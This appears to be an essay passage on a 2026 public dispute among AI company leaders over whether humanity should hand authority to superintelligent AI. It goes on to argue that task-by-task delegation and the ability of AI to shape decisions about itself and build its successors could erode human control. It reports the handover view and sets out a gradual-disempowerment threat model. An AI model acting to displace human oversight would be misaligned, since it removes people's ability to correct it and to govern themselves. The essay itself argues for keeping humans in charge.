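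### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever willingly give up control to AI. Mills (2026) broke the story on 25 November in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, which Yeni Şafak summarised in *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. According to her report, some Anthropic employees believe that humanity will and should safely hand over authority to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any person) instead of fighting to keep it. Critics replied that this would gradually erode human free will. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed the account, saying that Amodei had consistently supported human control and that the company trained Claude not to undermine it.

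Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, had written three days earlier that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman, who like Wang did not name Anthropic, had said that curing cancer was "a terrible sales pitch" if it meant people losing all control over their future, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have long claimed it makes better decisions than democracy, and that even if this were true, people should not trade self-government for efficiency. He said this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI", in a post reproduced at length in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He distinguished governing from particular jobs, such as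 driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Castro (2026) observes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the industry finds the two increasingly hard to keep apart.

Some of Amodei's earlier remarks fit this distinction better than others. In February he said of life-critical and safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, which could refer to jobs such as driving. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be leaders and order people around. He may have been predicting this without wanting it, but The Straits Times notes that his post did not address either remark.

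The three executives' public positions are closer than the headlines suggest. All three reject rule by AI, and their companies all sell models that take over more and more tasks. The people who reportedly favour a handover are unnamed. Amodei complained that some chief executives who call AI "just a tool" do nothing different in their products, and his rivals reportedly worried that talk of ceding control would provoke a political backlash. Both sides therefore had commercial reasons for what they said.

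None of them dealt with the possibility that handing over enough tasks amounts to handing over government. Imagine a minister who must approve 200 decisions in a 40-hour week. AI has drafted each one, predicted its effects and checked that it is legal. She has 12 minutes for each, and any adviser she asks uses the same AI. Nobody voted to hand over control, and she still holds all her legal powers, but she can seriously question only a few of the decisions. Amodei's distinction is a good answer to anyone who proposes rule by AI, but it does little to stop a society from reaching something similar one task at a time.

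### When permanent dependence is acceptable

Most countries could not give up electricity without many people dying, and hardly anyone wants to restore the ability to live without it. Hospitals keep generators only to cover short power cuts. In the removal test, the service lost each year, *S*, is so large that withdrawal is never worth considering. Yet people still control electricity in the ways that matter to them. They have replaced coal plants with gas and solar, regulated prices and banned dangerous wiring.

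TIME's *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* reports that Hassabis expects AI to affect society much as fire or electricity did. If the comparison holds, being unable to give up AI need not be bad. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree, describing a future in which AI produces most culture, but still for human audiences, as "not obviously bad in and of itself". However, they worry that people would be less able to change course if it went wrong.

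That worry reflects a difference between AI and electricity. Unlike electricity, AI can advise regulators, draft laws and write the news, so it can influence the decisions people make about AI. It also helps to build its successors. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026 and that each version speeds up work on the next. Electricity made workers more productive, but an electricity company's staff could still go on strike. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face told TIME that people often confuse AI that supplements human work with AI that replaces it.

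Dependence on AI carries little danger in many uses. A country that could no longer manage without AI translation would be in much the same position as one that cannot manage without electricity, as long as it could change suppliers and correct mistakes. Dependence is far more dangerous in the police, the army, the courts and elections, because people would need those institutions to correct problems everywhere else.

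A country could therefore accept lasting dependence in most fields and keep people in charge of these few. Kulveit and colleagues suggest similar limits but expect them to work only temporarily, because people try harder to get around more expensive rules. That is a reason to apply such rules where human work costs little compared with what it protects. The Netherlands already does this on a small scale by having people count its votes.
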